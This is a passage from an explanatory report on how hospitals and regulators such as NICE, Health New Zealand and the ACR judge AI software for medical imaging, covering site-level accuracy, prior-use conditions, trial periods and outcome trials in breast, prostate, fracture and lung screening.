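The simplest improvement is to ask for a table with one row per site, giving the number of patients with and without the disease, the scanner models, and the sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off fixed in advance. If the maker adjusted the cut-off for each site, the table should show this, because the buyer will need the same adjustment. The accuracy measure should also match how clinicians will use the product. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a test of MRI software at several centres, reports fairly consistent results for whole patients but noticeably lower AUCs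 at two sites for individual lesions.

A buyer can then set a minimum for the worst site, such as a sensitivity of 80%. Each site needs enough patients, because if many sites are small, at least one will probably have a poor result by chance. If the software truly detects 90% of patients at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 20 patients with the disease, there is a 36% chance that at least one will measure a sensitivity below 80%.

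Sanayei and colleagues calculated that, for software that detects 90% of patients with a disease, a hospital needs 94 such patients to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 80%, and 304 to have the same chance of showing that it is above 85%. The Swiss programme found 130 cancers in 22,673 mammograms, so a single site would have to screen about 16,400 women to collect 94. Few could do that within a year. Makers can add archived cancers, which has the drawbacks of enriched sets, or combine data from sites that use the same machine and serve similar patients. Combining sites this way would have been enough to expose the Philips problem in Switzerland, where the poor results depended on the machine.

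The buyer should also ask which hospitals supplied the images used to train the software and set its cut-off. Kelly and colleagues replaced any woman whose images the developers had used to train or test the software. This was sensible, but it suggests that some of the five services may have supplied images before. This matters because software can adapt to a hospital's machines without having seen a particular patient. A stricter rule would require at least some test sites that had supplied no images to the developers. If makers had also been required to list the scanner models in their training data, a clinic with Philips machines could have asked iCAD for evidence on those machines before buying.

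## Prior use, minimum operating periods and trial periods

Buyers have practical reasons to ask whether a program is already installed at several hospitals, even though this does not measure its accuracy. The first hospital to install a program risks finding that it will not connect to the image archive, or that the company does not respond when it stops working. Some buyers therefore accept only products that are already on sale or in use, and they can also set a minimum operating period. Others install the software and treat the first months as a trial.

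A hospital can learn within weeks or months whether the software runs reliably and how many patients it flags. Measuring how much disease it misses takes many more patients and, in cancer screening, years of follow-up.

### How buyers can word the condition

A prior-use condition can be very loose or fairly demanding, depending on what the supplier has to show.

| Condition | What the supplier has to show | What the buyer still doesn't know |
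|---|---|---|
| The product is on the market | Permission to sell it | Whether any hospital uses it |
| Hospitals have installed it | A list of sites | Whether clinicians look at its output |
| It has been in routine use for 12 months | Start dates at those sites | How accurate it was there |
| The sites will answer questions | Names of people to contact | What happened at sites the supplier left off the list |
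| The sites kept records | Counts of failures and flags | How many ill patients it missed |

Health New Zealand, the public health service, seems to have chosen the first kind in its 2026 tender for mammography software. The patient advocate Fay Sowerby (2026) writes in *A second set of eyes for BreastScreen Aotearoa* that it asked for "in-market" products. Neither her account nor *Health NZ to invest $4.4M in AI solutions for breast screening*, by the journalist Rebecca McBeth (2026), mentions a minimum number of hospitals or months. Moscow's 2019 rule was of the second kind, since it required working installations for some products.

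A minimum operating period in months is easy to check but a poor measure of experience. A clinic that takes 20 chest X-rays a day will have run the software on about 7,300 images after a year, while a large hospital that takes 300 a day will have run it on about 110,000. A buyer who instead requires a minimum number of scans would treat the two more equally.

The buyer also has to decide which product a minimum operating period applies to. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the scope for an assessment of seven products, lists DeepHealth's Prostate Suite, previously called Quantib Prostate. Quantib Prostate had a CE mark, but ProstateAI, listed in the same entry, was still going through approval. A buyer could reasonably count hospitals' years of using Quantib Prostate as evidence about the company, but hardly as evidence about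 ProstateAI.

Restarting the minimum operating period after every update gives makers a reason to hold back improvements. But if updates never restart it, a new version can qualify on an old version's record, even though an update can shift the scores considerably, as happened with the TB software. One compromise is to count the period from the last update that changed the scores or the recommended cut-off, and to ask for the version history that shows when this happened.

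Suppliers normally choose which hospitals to name as references. If ten hospitals installed a program and four removed it because of false alarms, the supplier could still name three satisfied customers, and a buyer who phoned them would not hear about the four that removed it. A buyer learns more by asking for a list of every hospital that has installed the product, with the dates on which any of them stopped using it.

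Prior-use conditions also favour established companies. If every hospital required a year of routine use, no new product could complete its first year. Companies can get around this by offering free pilots, but the hospitals that accept them take on the risk for everyone else. NICE addresses this by giving products temporary approval, with conditions, while hospitals collect evidence.

### What a year of use can reveal

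For example, a screening clinic might read 10,000 mammograms in a year with the software running alongside its radiologists. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer, there would be 60 cancers, of which the software might flag 54.

| What the clinic counts | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that staff had to send to the software twice | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 1.7% to 2.3% |
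| Women flagged | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| Women with cancer whom the software flagged | 54 of 60 (90%) | 80% to 95% |

The first two results are measured on all 10,000 women, so a year is more than enough. The third is measured on only the 60 women with cancer. Software that catches 80% of cancers would still score 90% or better on 60 cancers about 3% of the time, so the clinic can be fairly confident that its software catches more than 80%. It can't tell whether the true figure is 84% or 94%. To estimate the figure to within three percentage points, the clinic would need about 380 cancers, or more than six years of screening.

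The clinic would likewise notice a large change over time in the number of women flagged, but not a moderate fall in the software's sensitivity. In an average month the clinic reads 833 mammograms and the software flags about 83 women, and by chance alone that number would vary between roughly 66 and 100 in nearly every month. If an update to the mammography machines tripled the flags, as one nearly did in Scotland, the clinic would notice within days. But only about five women a month have cancer. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would flag on average one fewer of them each month, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

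A hospital learns more about practical matters from a full year of use than from a trial of a few weeks, because a year is likely to include an update to the image archive, a change of staff and a holiday period when temporary doctors read the scans. The hospital also learns how fast the company repairs a fault, which no accuracy study measures.

Radiologists will soon object to software that marks skin folds as tumours or slows down the reading list, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the software works well. Radiologists may have stopped looking at the marks, or they may trust the software too much, in which case complaints would fall while the clinic missed more cancers.

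#### Counting the missed cancers

At the end of the year, the clinic doesn't know about all 60 cancers, although the example assumed it did. If the radiologists caught four of the six cancers the software missed, the clinic knows of 58 and calculates a sensitivity of 93%. If the software had read the mammograms alone, the clinic would know of only the 54 cancers the software found and would calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

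The remaining cancers are found when a woman notices a lump or attends her next screening. Women in New Zealand's programme can have a mammogram every two years, so the clinic may have to wait two years to learn the outcome for a woman screened on the last day of a year of use. A full count for the first year is therefore ready about three years after the software starts running, so a supplier with a 12-month record cannot have one.

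The length of follow-up can also greatly change the result. The Swedish radiologists in the study by Schurz and colleagues seemed far less sensitive when cancers were counted over three years instead of one. Some of the later cancers were probably too small to see on the first mammogram, or had not begun to grow. A buyer comparing two hospitals' records needs to check that both followed the women for the same length of time.

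Results for smaller groups of patients are much less certain. If a tenth of the women in the example belong to an ethnic minority, about six of them have cancer. If the software flags five of those six, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. A hospital could use the software for several years without learning whether it works worse for those women.

A record from one hospital also lacks a comparison. It shows how many cancers the hospital found with the software, but not how many it would have found without it. Estimating that requires figures from before the installation or from a similar hospital without the software.

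### New Zealand's breast screening tender

Health New Zealand plans to measure accuracy on its own population before it relies on any product. Its national programme, BreastScreen Aotearoa, screens around 270,000 women a year, and two readers examine each mammogram without seeing each other's result. The programme is short of breast radiologists and has had more women to screen since it began raising its upper age limit from 69 to 74 in October 2025.

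In February 2026 the agency asked companies for information about suitable software. *BreastScreen Aotearoa seeks AI solutions to address workforce pressures* (McBeth, 2026) reports that a product would have to detect cancer at least as well as the programme's radiologists and show diagnostic accuracy in Māori and Pacific women. The tender, worth NZ$4.4 million over three years, followed in May with a deadline of 22 June. It covers software that reads mammograms and reports breast density, but not software that predicts a woman's future risk of cancer. Under the plan, the software would do one of the two readings.

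#### Old mammograms first, then new ones

Health New Zealand planned to start testing in July 2026. It would first run the software on old mammograms with known outcomes, including sets from Māori, Pacific and Asian women, and then compare it with radiologists on new mammograms. In the second phase it would connect the software to the screening workflow and start using it. The third phase would cover support after that, across the programme's eight lead providers.

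Old mammograms can be checked against later diagnoses. If a woman had a mammogram in 2023, the programme should know by 2026 whether a cancer turned up afterwards, including one that both readers missed. The agency can also choose how many cancers to include, which helps with groups that would otherwise be too small. If a group makes up a tenth of the women screened, one year of mammograms from the whole country includes about 160 of its cancers, at six per 1,000. If the software caught 90% of them, the confidence interval would be about 85% to 94%, which is still wide but much narrower than the interval from a single clinic with six cancers.

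But old images can come from machines that a provider has since replaced or updated. New mammograms show within a few weeks whether the cut-off still works on today's machines, as they did for Google's software in London. They are less useful for counting missed cancers, because for the first two years the software's results can only be compared with what the radiologists found. Both tests are therefore needed, and a good result on one would not make up for a bad result on the other.

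The archive does not yet have full two-year follow-up for women over 69. According to the New Zealand Government's *Free breast screening extends to women aged 71 from today* (2026), the programme had screened more than 26,000 women in the new age groups by October 2026 and found 363 cancers. That is about 14 per 1,000, more than twice the rate in the example. The first of these women attended in October 2025, so the first full two-year follow-up ends in October 2027. Until then, Health New Zealand can test the software on the cancers its readers found in women over 69, but its count of the cancers they missed will be incomplete.

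#### Locked models and disagreements

The software must work with every type of mammography machine in the programme and keep patients' data in New Zealand or Australia. Its models must be locked, meaning they cannot keep learning from the mammograms they read, and the company needs the customer's approval before it releases an update. Otherwise, the agency could test one program in 2026 and be running a different one in 2028. Under a US change control plan, by contrast, the maker could release planned updates itself. To judge updates, Health New Zealand will need to keep some test mammograms that the company has never seen.

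A locked model can become less accurate if the machines or the patients change, so it needs monitoring even under this rule. Sowerby wants the programme to audit the software by age, ethnicity, breast density, provider and machine type, and to count false alarms, missed cancers and cancers that appear between screenings.

She also asks what happens when the software and the human reader disagree. If a flag from either is enough to recall a woman, the programme will find more cancers but recall more healthy women. If another radiologist settles the disagreement, they may dismiss a correct flag. Two programmes could therefore use the same software at the same cut-off and get different results. A record of prior use from a country with a different rule for disagreements would be of limited help to New Zealand.

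#### Since the deadline

Health New Zealand does not appear to have announced a supplier or any test results by early December 2026. The New Zealand Government's *New mobile units expand access to breast screening* (2026), published in September, covers mobile clinics and older women. The government's October statement covers the same subjects and doesn't mention AI. The original schedule left only a few weeks between the deadline and the start of testing, so a delay would not be surprising.

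### Temporary approval while evidence is gathered

In England, NICE can recommend a product for a fixed period on condition that the company collects evidence, and then decide whether the health service should adopt it permanently. NICE calls this process an early value assessment or, more recently, an early-use assessment. It suits products that already have permission to be sold and could meet a national need, but that few hospitals have used.

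#### Four fracture products

In January 2025 NICE allowed four programs that look for broken bones on X-rays to be used in urgent care for two years. Its committee considered 16 studies in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), eight of them on BoneView alone. In one study, emergency doctors found 61% of fractures without BoneView and 74% with it. In another, RBfracture raised sensitivity from 74% to 83%. None of the studies took place in the NHS.

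NICE allowed only research use of a fifth product, qMSK, because it found no studies comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software. The committee considered the clinical risk low for the other four because a clinician in urgent care looks at every X-ray, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer later writes the definitive report.

The companies had to collect the missing evidence, which NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) sets out in detail. It shows how uneven the starting point was:

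| Evidence in January 2025 | BoneView | Rayvolve | RBfracture | TechCare Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Available | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Effects on patients and services | Limited | Limited | Limited | None |
| Accuracy in subgroups | None | None | None | None |
| Cost of setting up the system | None | None | None | None |

NICE will not recommend a product for routine use unless the company fills the first two gaps. It suggests two studies for doing so.

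In one type of study, clinicians read the same X-rays with and without the software, and researchers compare both readings with a reference standard, ideally a panel of experts who work without the software. NICE also wants results for the software alone, which separate its errors from the clinicians' errors and let researchers compare later versions directly. The study should record every image the software could not process, and the reason.

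The second study would compare the periods before and after installation. Researchers would count, among other things, patients called back after the radiologist's review and unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, if a hospital installs the software at the end of an icy winter, referrals will probably fall whether or not the software helps. NICE therefore suggests also collecting data from a centre that has not installed it. NICE prefers randomised trials for comparing treatments when they can answer the question, but does not require one here.

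Companies had six months to confirm that agreements were in place to collect the data. They must report to NICE every year, and tell it about new safety concerns and software changes that affect the studies. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the data are late or seem unlikely to fill the gaps. The two years end in January 2027, so NICE has yet to decide whether the NHS should adopt any of the four routinely.

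#### Five prostate MRI products

NICE published a similar draft for prostate MRI on 23 October 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. In June, its project page had listed the draft for August and the final version for 12 November. The guidance was still a draft when Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) described it on 2 December.

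The software marks areas of the prostate where cancer may be present and rates how suspicious they are. A single radiologist usually reads the scan, and a man whose scan scores 3 or more out of 5 should be offered a biopsy. Under NICE's draft guidance, hospitals could use AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate for two years with NHS funding. NICE wants more research on hProstate and mdProstate before hospitals use them this way.

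Over those two years, the companies will have to show that their software is accurate in actual use. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026), NICE also wants to know how the software affects the number of biopsies, waiting times for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' workload, and patients' outcomes.

Three of the five products (AI-Rad Companion, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate) were already in use in the NHS in March 2026, according to the scope, but in October the committee still wanted evidence on how the products perform in routine NHS practice. These three would easily have met a prior-use condition, but hospitals had evidently not turned that use into evidence the committee could rely on.

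Data from ordinary use are especially likely to overstate accuracy here, because men with reassuring scans often have no biopsy. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 men have a cancer that needs treatment, and that radiologists using the software flag 225 of them. All 225 have a biopsy, which confirms the cancer. Five of the 25 men with a missed cancer ask for a biopsy anyway, so the hospital knows about 230 cancers. It would calculate a sensitivity of 98% (225 of 230), when the true figure is 90% (225 of 250). NICE's scope uses the outcome of further investigations as the reference standard, so a good study has to follow the men who did not have a biopsy.

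The same difficulty applies to an NHS pilot of same-day prostate results, which covers around 10,000 scans at up to 15 hospitals. Men whom the software rates as high risk go straight to a radiologist and can have a biopsy on the spot, according to Health Tech World's *NHS to pilot AI giving same-day prostate cancer results* (2025). The hospitals will soon know whether those men get a diagnosis faster, but they will learn about cancers among the men with a low rating only by following them up.

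The NHS has also asked suppliers to complete a questionnaire that will inform how it buys AI for prostate MRI, according to Stotles' *AI used with MRI for the diagnosis of prostate cancer*. The notice sets no budget or contract dates, so buyers could still ask for failure rates and follow-up data from each hospital using a product.

#### Thirteen chest X-ray products

NICE's 2023 decision on lung cancer software for chest X-rays was stricter. NICE recommended all 13 products only for research, including Lunit INSIGHT CXR, qXR and InferRead DR Chest, brands that WHO later accepted for TB. WHO's decision was about a different disease and mostly different patients. NICE found no evidence comparing how accurately clinicians read such X-rays with and without the software. It was concerned that the software could lead doctors to miss cancers or send healthy people for CT scans.

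Hospitals that already used such software could continue only with a clinician reading each X-ray and under a proper evaluation. They were also supposed to research the open questions, including how often the software fails or rejects an image, how many more patients go for a CT scan, how much time clinicians spend reading X-rays, and how well the software works when a good image is hard to get, such as in patients with a curved spine. NICE thus treated existing use as an opportunity to collect evidence and gave it no weight as evidence.

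The government set aside £21 million for AI diagnostics in June 2023, and NICE expected evaluations at the funded hospitals to supply some of the missing data. One of NICE's questions was whether the software shortens the wait for a CT scan and a diagnosis. A trial covering more than 93,000 X-rays found that it did not speed up diagnosis, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day, and 477 had one within the 72 hours that the NHS recommends. The researchers argued that hospitals need to reorganise everything that happens after the software flags an X-ray, including how they book CT scans. A hospital with spare CT appointments might see a different result, but accuracy records would not show this.

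#### For and against temporary approval

NICE's approach gives new companies a way into the market, and the data come from the health service that will use the product. Hospitals also learn about installation costs, for which none of the four fracture products had evidence. If hospitals routinely bought products after a year of use elsewhere, each would have to answer these questions itself.

NICE makes the companies responsible for collecting and analysing the data, so the evidence has some of the same weaknesses as papers by vendors. Hospitals that volunteer early may be better organised than the rest. Withdrawing the software may also be harder than it looks in the guidance, because by then staff will have changed how they work, and a hospital may have signed a contract longer than two years. NICE tells centres negotiating contract lengths and licence costs to bear in mind that its recommendations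 may change.

Some harms may also take longer than two years to appear. For the fracture products, NICE notes that clinicians could come to rely on the software and lose skill in reading X-rays. It suggests that they read each X-ray before looking at the software's result. A study comparing their unaided reading before and after two years of use could detect a loss of skill, but a count of missed fractures might not, since the software would catch some fractures that clinicians had stopped noticing.

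### How long a trial period should last

The right length for a trial period depends on how common the disease is and how soon someone discovers a mistake. Fractures are common, and the radiologist's report usually reveals a missed one within days or weeks. If a fifth of 10,000 X-rays show a fracture and the software finds 90% of those 2,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 91%. NICE's two-year period is therefore ample for measuring accuracy on fractures, although it also has to cover installation, analysis and reporting.

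NICE has allowed five AI programs that look for growths in the bowel during colonoscopy to be used for four years while researchers collect more evidence, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*.

A large breast screening programme can collect cases faster by including more women, but it cannot shorten the follow-up needed to find missed cancers. In November 2026 England began a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At six cancers per 1,000 women, that makes about 4,200 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within one percentage point. The trial runs at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so an average site would see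 fewer than 50 cancers a year, too few to draw a firm conclusion from its own results. Because women in England are invited for screening every three years, cancers that the trial misses in its last months may not be found until about 2032.

A buyer who cannot wait that long can set a short trial with goals that suit its length. In three months, a hospital can check that the software processes at least 98% of images, flags a share of patients within an agreed range on every scanner, and returns results before the radiologist opens the scan. Requiring 90% sensitivity after three months would give the buyer false confidence or lead it to reject a good product over two or three cases.

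### Checks on the hospital

These records exist only if someone at the hospital keeps them. On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Its assessors will check how a facility chooses, installs and oversees its software, trains its staff and secures its data, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). They will also check whether the facility tests each program locally before relying on it and continues to monitor its performance afterwards. Each facility must keep an inventory of its AI software.

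The accreditation programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, so nobody yet knows whether accredited facilities catch problems sooner than others. It covers both FDA-cleared products and some AI that the FDA does not regulate, which is useful because a hospital may depend on both and the special controls apply only to cleared products. A hospital that runs programs from a dozen companies needs the inventory to find out which programs a scanner update might affect.

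Accreditation could also make prior-use conditions more useful. A buyer who phones a reference hospital usually hears an opinion. If the hospital tested the software when it was installed and has tracked its flags and failures monthly since then, the buyer can ask for the figures. The buyer would still learn little from them about missed disease unless the hospital also followed up its patients.

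The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September by the UK's medicines and devices agency, the MHRA, considers how the whole system should divide this work and makes recommendations for a future set of rules. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a family doctor, write in the foreword that any technology "has to prove its worth", which requires evidence of its benefits, its safety and its consequences later in a patient's care.

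The recommendations have three chapters: regulation in proportion to risk over a product's whole life, responsibility and safe management across the system, and trust, transparency and predictability. Regulation over a product's whole life usually means that checks continue after sale, when most of the evidence from use becomes available. The second chapter is relevant to a hospital that notices a jump in false alarms and must work out whether the software company, the scanner manufacturer or its own staff should act. The Commission can only advise, so the existing rules apply to British hospitals until the government or the regulator changes them.

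## Whether accuracy evidence predicts benefit to patients

A hospital can confirm that its software is accurate and reliable without knowing whether it makes patients better off. On Fryback and Thornbury's six-level scale, accuracy is level 2 and patient outcomes are level 5. For patients to benefit, the clinician has to see the software's output, act on it correctly and change the patient's tests or treatment, and the change has to help. Some of the potential benefit is lost at each step. If the software flags 100 cancers that radiologists would have missed, and each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time, only about 24 patients benefit.

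### Where the benefit disappears

#### No output to see

Accuracy figures often cover only the images that the software processed, so they don't reflect the patients whose scans it can't process. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The study had to exclude 4,354 of the women (8.7%), for example because a woman had breast implants or her examination did not have the usual four images. In practice, two people would still have to read those mammograms.

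#### Clinicians who overrule the software or trust it too much

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, one or more colleagues decide whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader's original decision with the software's and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the results. The records covered 39 months after each mammogram, so the researchers could also count cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, and those found at the next screening.

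| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by the first reader or the software | Recalled after arbitration | Recalled after arbitration, two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. Experts had located 84 of these cancers on the images. In 36 cases the software had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss it, but in 24 cases it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators also removed most of the false alarms, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%.

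Kelly and colleagues had tested the same version of the software without arbitrators. It caught 25% of interval cancers on its own, and cancer detection rose by 17.7% in a simulation where it replaced the second reader. With real arbitrators, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers, a difference that could be chance. The studies covered different women, but the arbitrators probably account for much of the gap between the two studies' results. The software would still have helped the London centres by cutting the number of readings by 46%, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

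Clinicians can also rely too much on AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Most of this evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies, so it shows that over-reliance happens but not how often in clinics.

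Over-reliance may also weaken clinicians' skills. In one study of colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Because the study compared two periods, something else may have caused the drop.

#### Faster reports, same treatment

Chest X-ray software clearly failed at the third step in a British trial, where it did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at five NHS trusts and used X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

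| Median time from the X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| A CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| A lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| The start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and saving 13 hours made no difference to a wait of several weeks. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ either. Faster reading can help if the hospital acts on it. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A US submission for triage software normally reports accuracy and the time to an alert, and neither would have predicted the result of the British trial.

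The software might do more good as a second opinion. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal but the software flagged. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal. But the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. The paper's abstract gives a smaller figure, about 76%, because it counts 1,756 unreviewed disagreements as needing action.

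#### Extra findings that do not help

Software that finds more is not always better for patients, because some of the extra findings are false alarms. Radiologists at University Hospitals of Derby and Burton found that mammography software would have recalled more women than their human readers and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. Following the software would have sent more healthy women for further tests.

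The chest X-ray trial may show the same problem in practice. On prioritisation days, 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within two weeks, compared with 3.0% on other days, but doctors diagnosed slightly fewer lung cancers (269 against 289). The flags may have prompted extra scans that found nothing, though other differences between the days could also explain such a small gap.

Other extra findings are real but harmless. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that marks growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Many of these never become cancer, but doctors usually remove them, and the patient may need another colonoscopy sooner. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

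The equivalent problem in breast screening is overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed. Researchers can only estimate how often it happens by comparing large groups. The UK National Screening Committee warns in its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) that AI that finds such cancers could shift the balance between the benefits and harms of screening.

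### How many devices have outcome trials

Few makers have run trials that could reveal these failures. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026, covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of them.

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| On the FDA's list | 1,357 | 100% |
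| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed paper from such a trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to manage daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for these outcomes, and three measured the effect on workflow. Only three trials were for radiology devices. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had about 500 participants or fewer.

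The researchers first ran an automated search of PubMed for the names of devices and makers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used a program to collect trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries. Finally, they searched PubMed for papers that carry the same numbers, which come from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials.

This method probably misses many papers. A trial's paper is easy to find this way only if the maker put the trial number in its FDA summary and the paper's PubMed record contains it too. Most accuracy studies have no trial number, and a trial that starts after clearance will not be in the original summary. The British chest X-ray trial is on a different register. The researchers also could not open every FDA summary. In Europe, reviewers searched by product name and found at least one paper for about two thirds of products. The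 count of 12 therefore does not mean that the other 1,345 devices have no published evidence.

Other searches find more trials, but still few. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported an earlier count of 148 devices with prospective testing, 22 of them in randomised trials. Lin and colleagues found six randomised trials among the 368 FDA files that described the type of study.

The count of three is strict, as it includes only trials whose main outcome was patient-centred. The researchers also did not compare AI with other medical devices, many of which reach the US market through the same procedure. But even if they missed nine trials out of ten, only about 2% of the devices would have had such a trial.

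### Breast screening, from old mammograms to randomised trials

The evidence has gone furthest in breast screening, where national programmes keep the images and later diagnoses of very large numbers of women.

#### A million Norwegian examinations

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025) used images from 1,017,208 examinations at ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination. The software gave each examination two scores, one designed to identify women who are almost certainly healthy and the other those who probably have cancer.

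| | Lowest 70% on the first score | Highest 3% on the second score |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations, approximately | 712,000 | 30,500 |
| Cancers found at screening (5,977) | 107 (1.8%) | 4,871 (81.5%) |
| Interval cancers (1,812) | 625 (34.5%) | 344 (19.0%) |

If nobody had read the lowest 70%, the programme would have missed 107 of the cancers it found over 18 years. About one woman in six in the highest 3% had cancer, and 344 of these women had interval cancers that the programme had missed. But the radiologists found 1,106 cancers outside the highest 3%, so software that replaced both radiologists and flagged only that 3% would have missed far more of the cancers they found than it added.

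The 344 cancers are a potential gain for a programme that combines software with radiologists. Old images can't show how many of these women a radiologist would have recalled, and the London arbitrators dismissed most flags of this kind. The images also can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped the women.

#### The MASAI trial

In a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI, researchers assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, the program whose AUC varied so much in the NICE briefing. In the Transpara group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

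The interim results showed that detection had not fallen. Later analyses reported the effect on detection in the whole trial and on interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancer results.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
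| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which the researchers had decided beforehand must not be more than 20% higher with AI. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% difference amounts to roughly 82 women with interval cancers against 93, though a news report, RACGP's *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection*, treats it as a proven benefit. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these numbers are small too.

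The trial does not show how many of the extra detections benefited patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The remaining 1.2 would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, perhaps at a more advanced stage, and some might never have harmed anyone. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them in the AI group.

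An expert panel is more confident in its paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It argues that most of the additional cancers found with AI were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit. This is a reasonable argument against the worst case, in which AI mainly finds non-invasive changes. But an invasive cancer that grows very slowly would also be small and confined to the breast, so these features cannot show whether finding the additional cancers helps patients.

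None of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. If four in every 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer within ten years and AI lowers this rate by 5%, a trial would need about 1.5 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

#### The EDITH trial

The English trial that began in November 2026 is called EDITH. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a public trial register, sets out the plan. The unit of randomisation is the clinic day, and each day falls into one of three groups:

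- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and the software then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
- The software reads it first. One person then reads the mammograms that it rates as low risk, and two read those it rates as high risk.

Disagreements go to arbitration, which also covers all mammograms in the third group that the software rates as very high risk. Each centre uses one approved product, chosen at random. If the software can't read a woman's images, two people read them, but she still counts in her original group, so the trial will capture the loss that Warren and colleagues had to leave out.

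The main outcomes are the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. The researchers regard one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. They will analyse interval cancers, a secondary outcome, after more than three years of follow-up. With 660,000 women planned, each group would be about four times as large as in MASAI, so the estimate for interval cancers should be roughly twice as precise.

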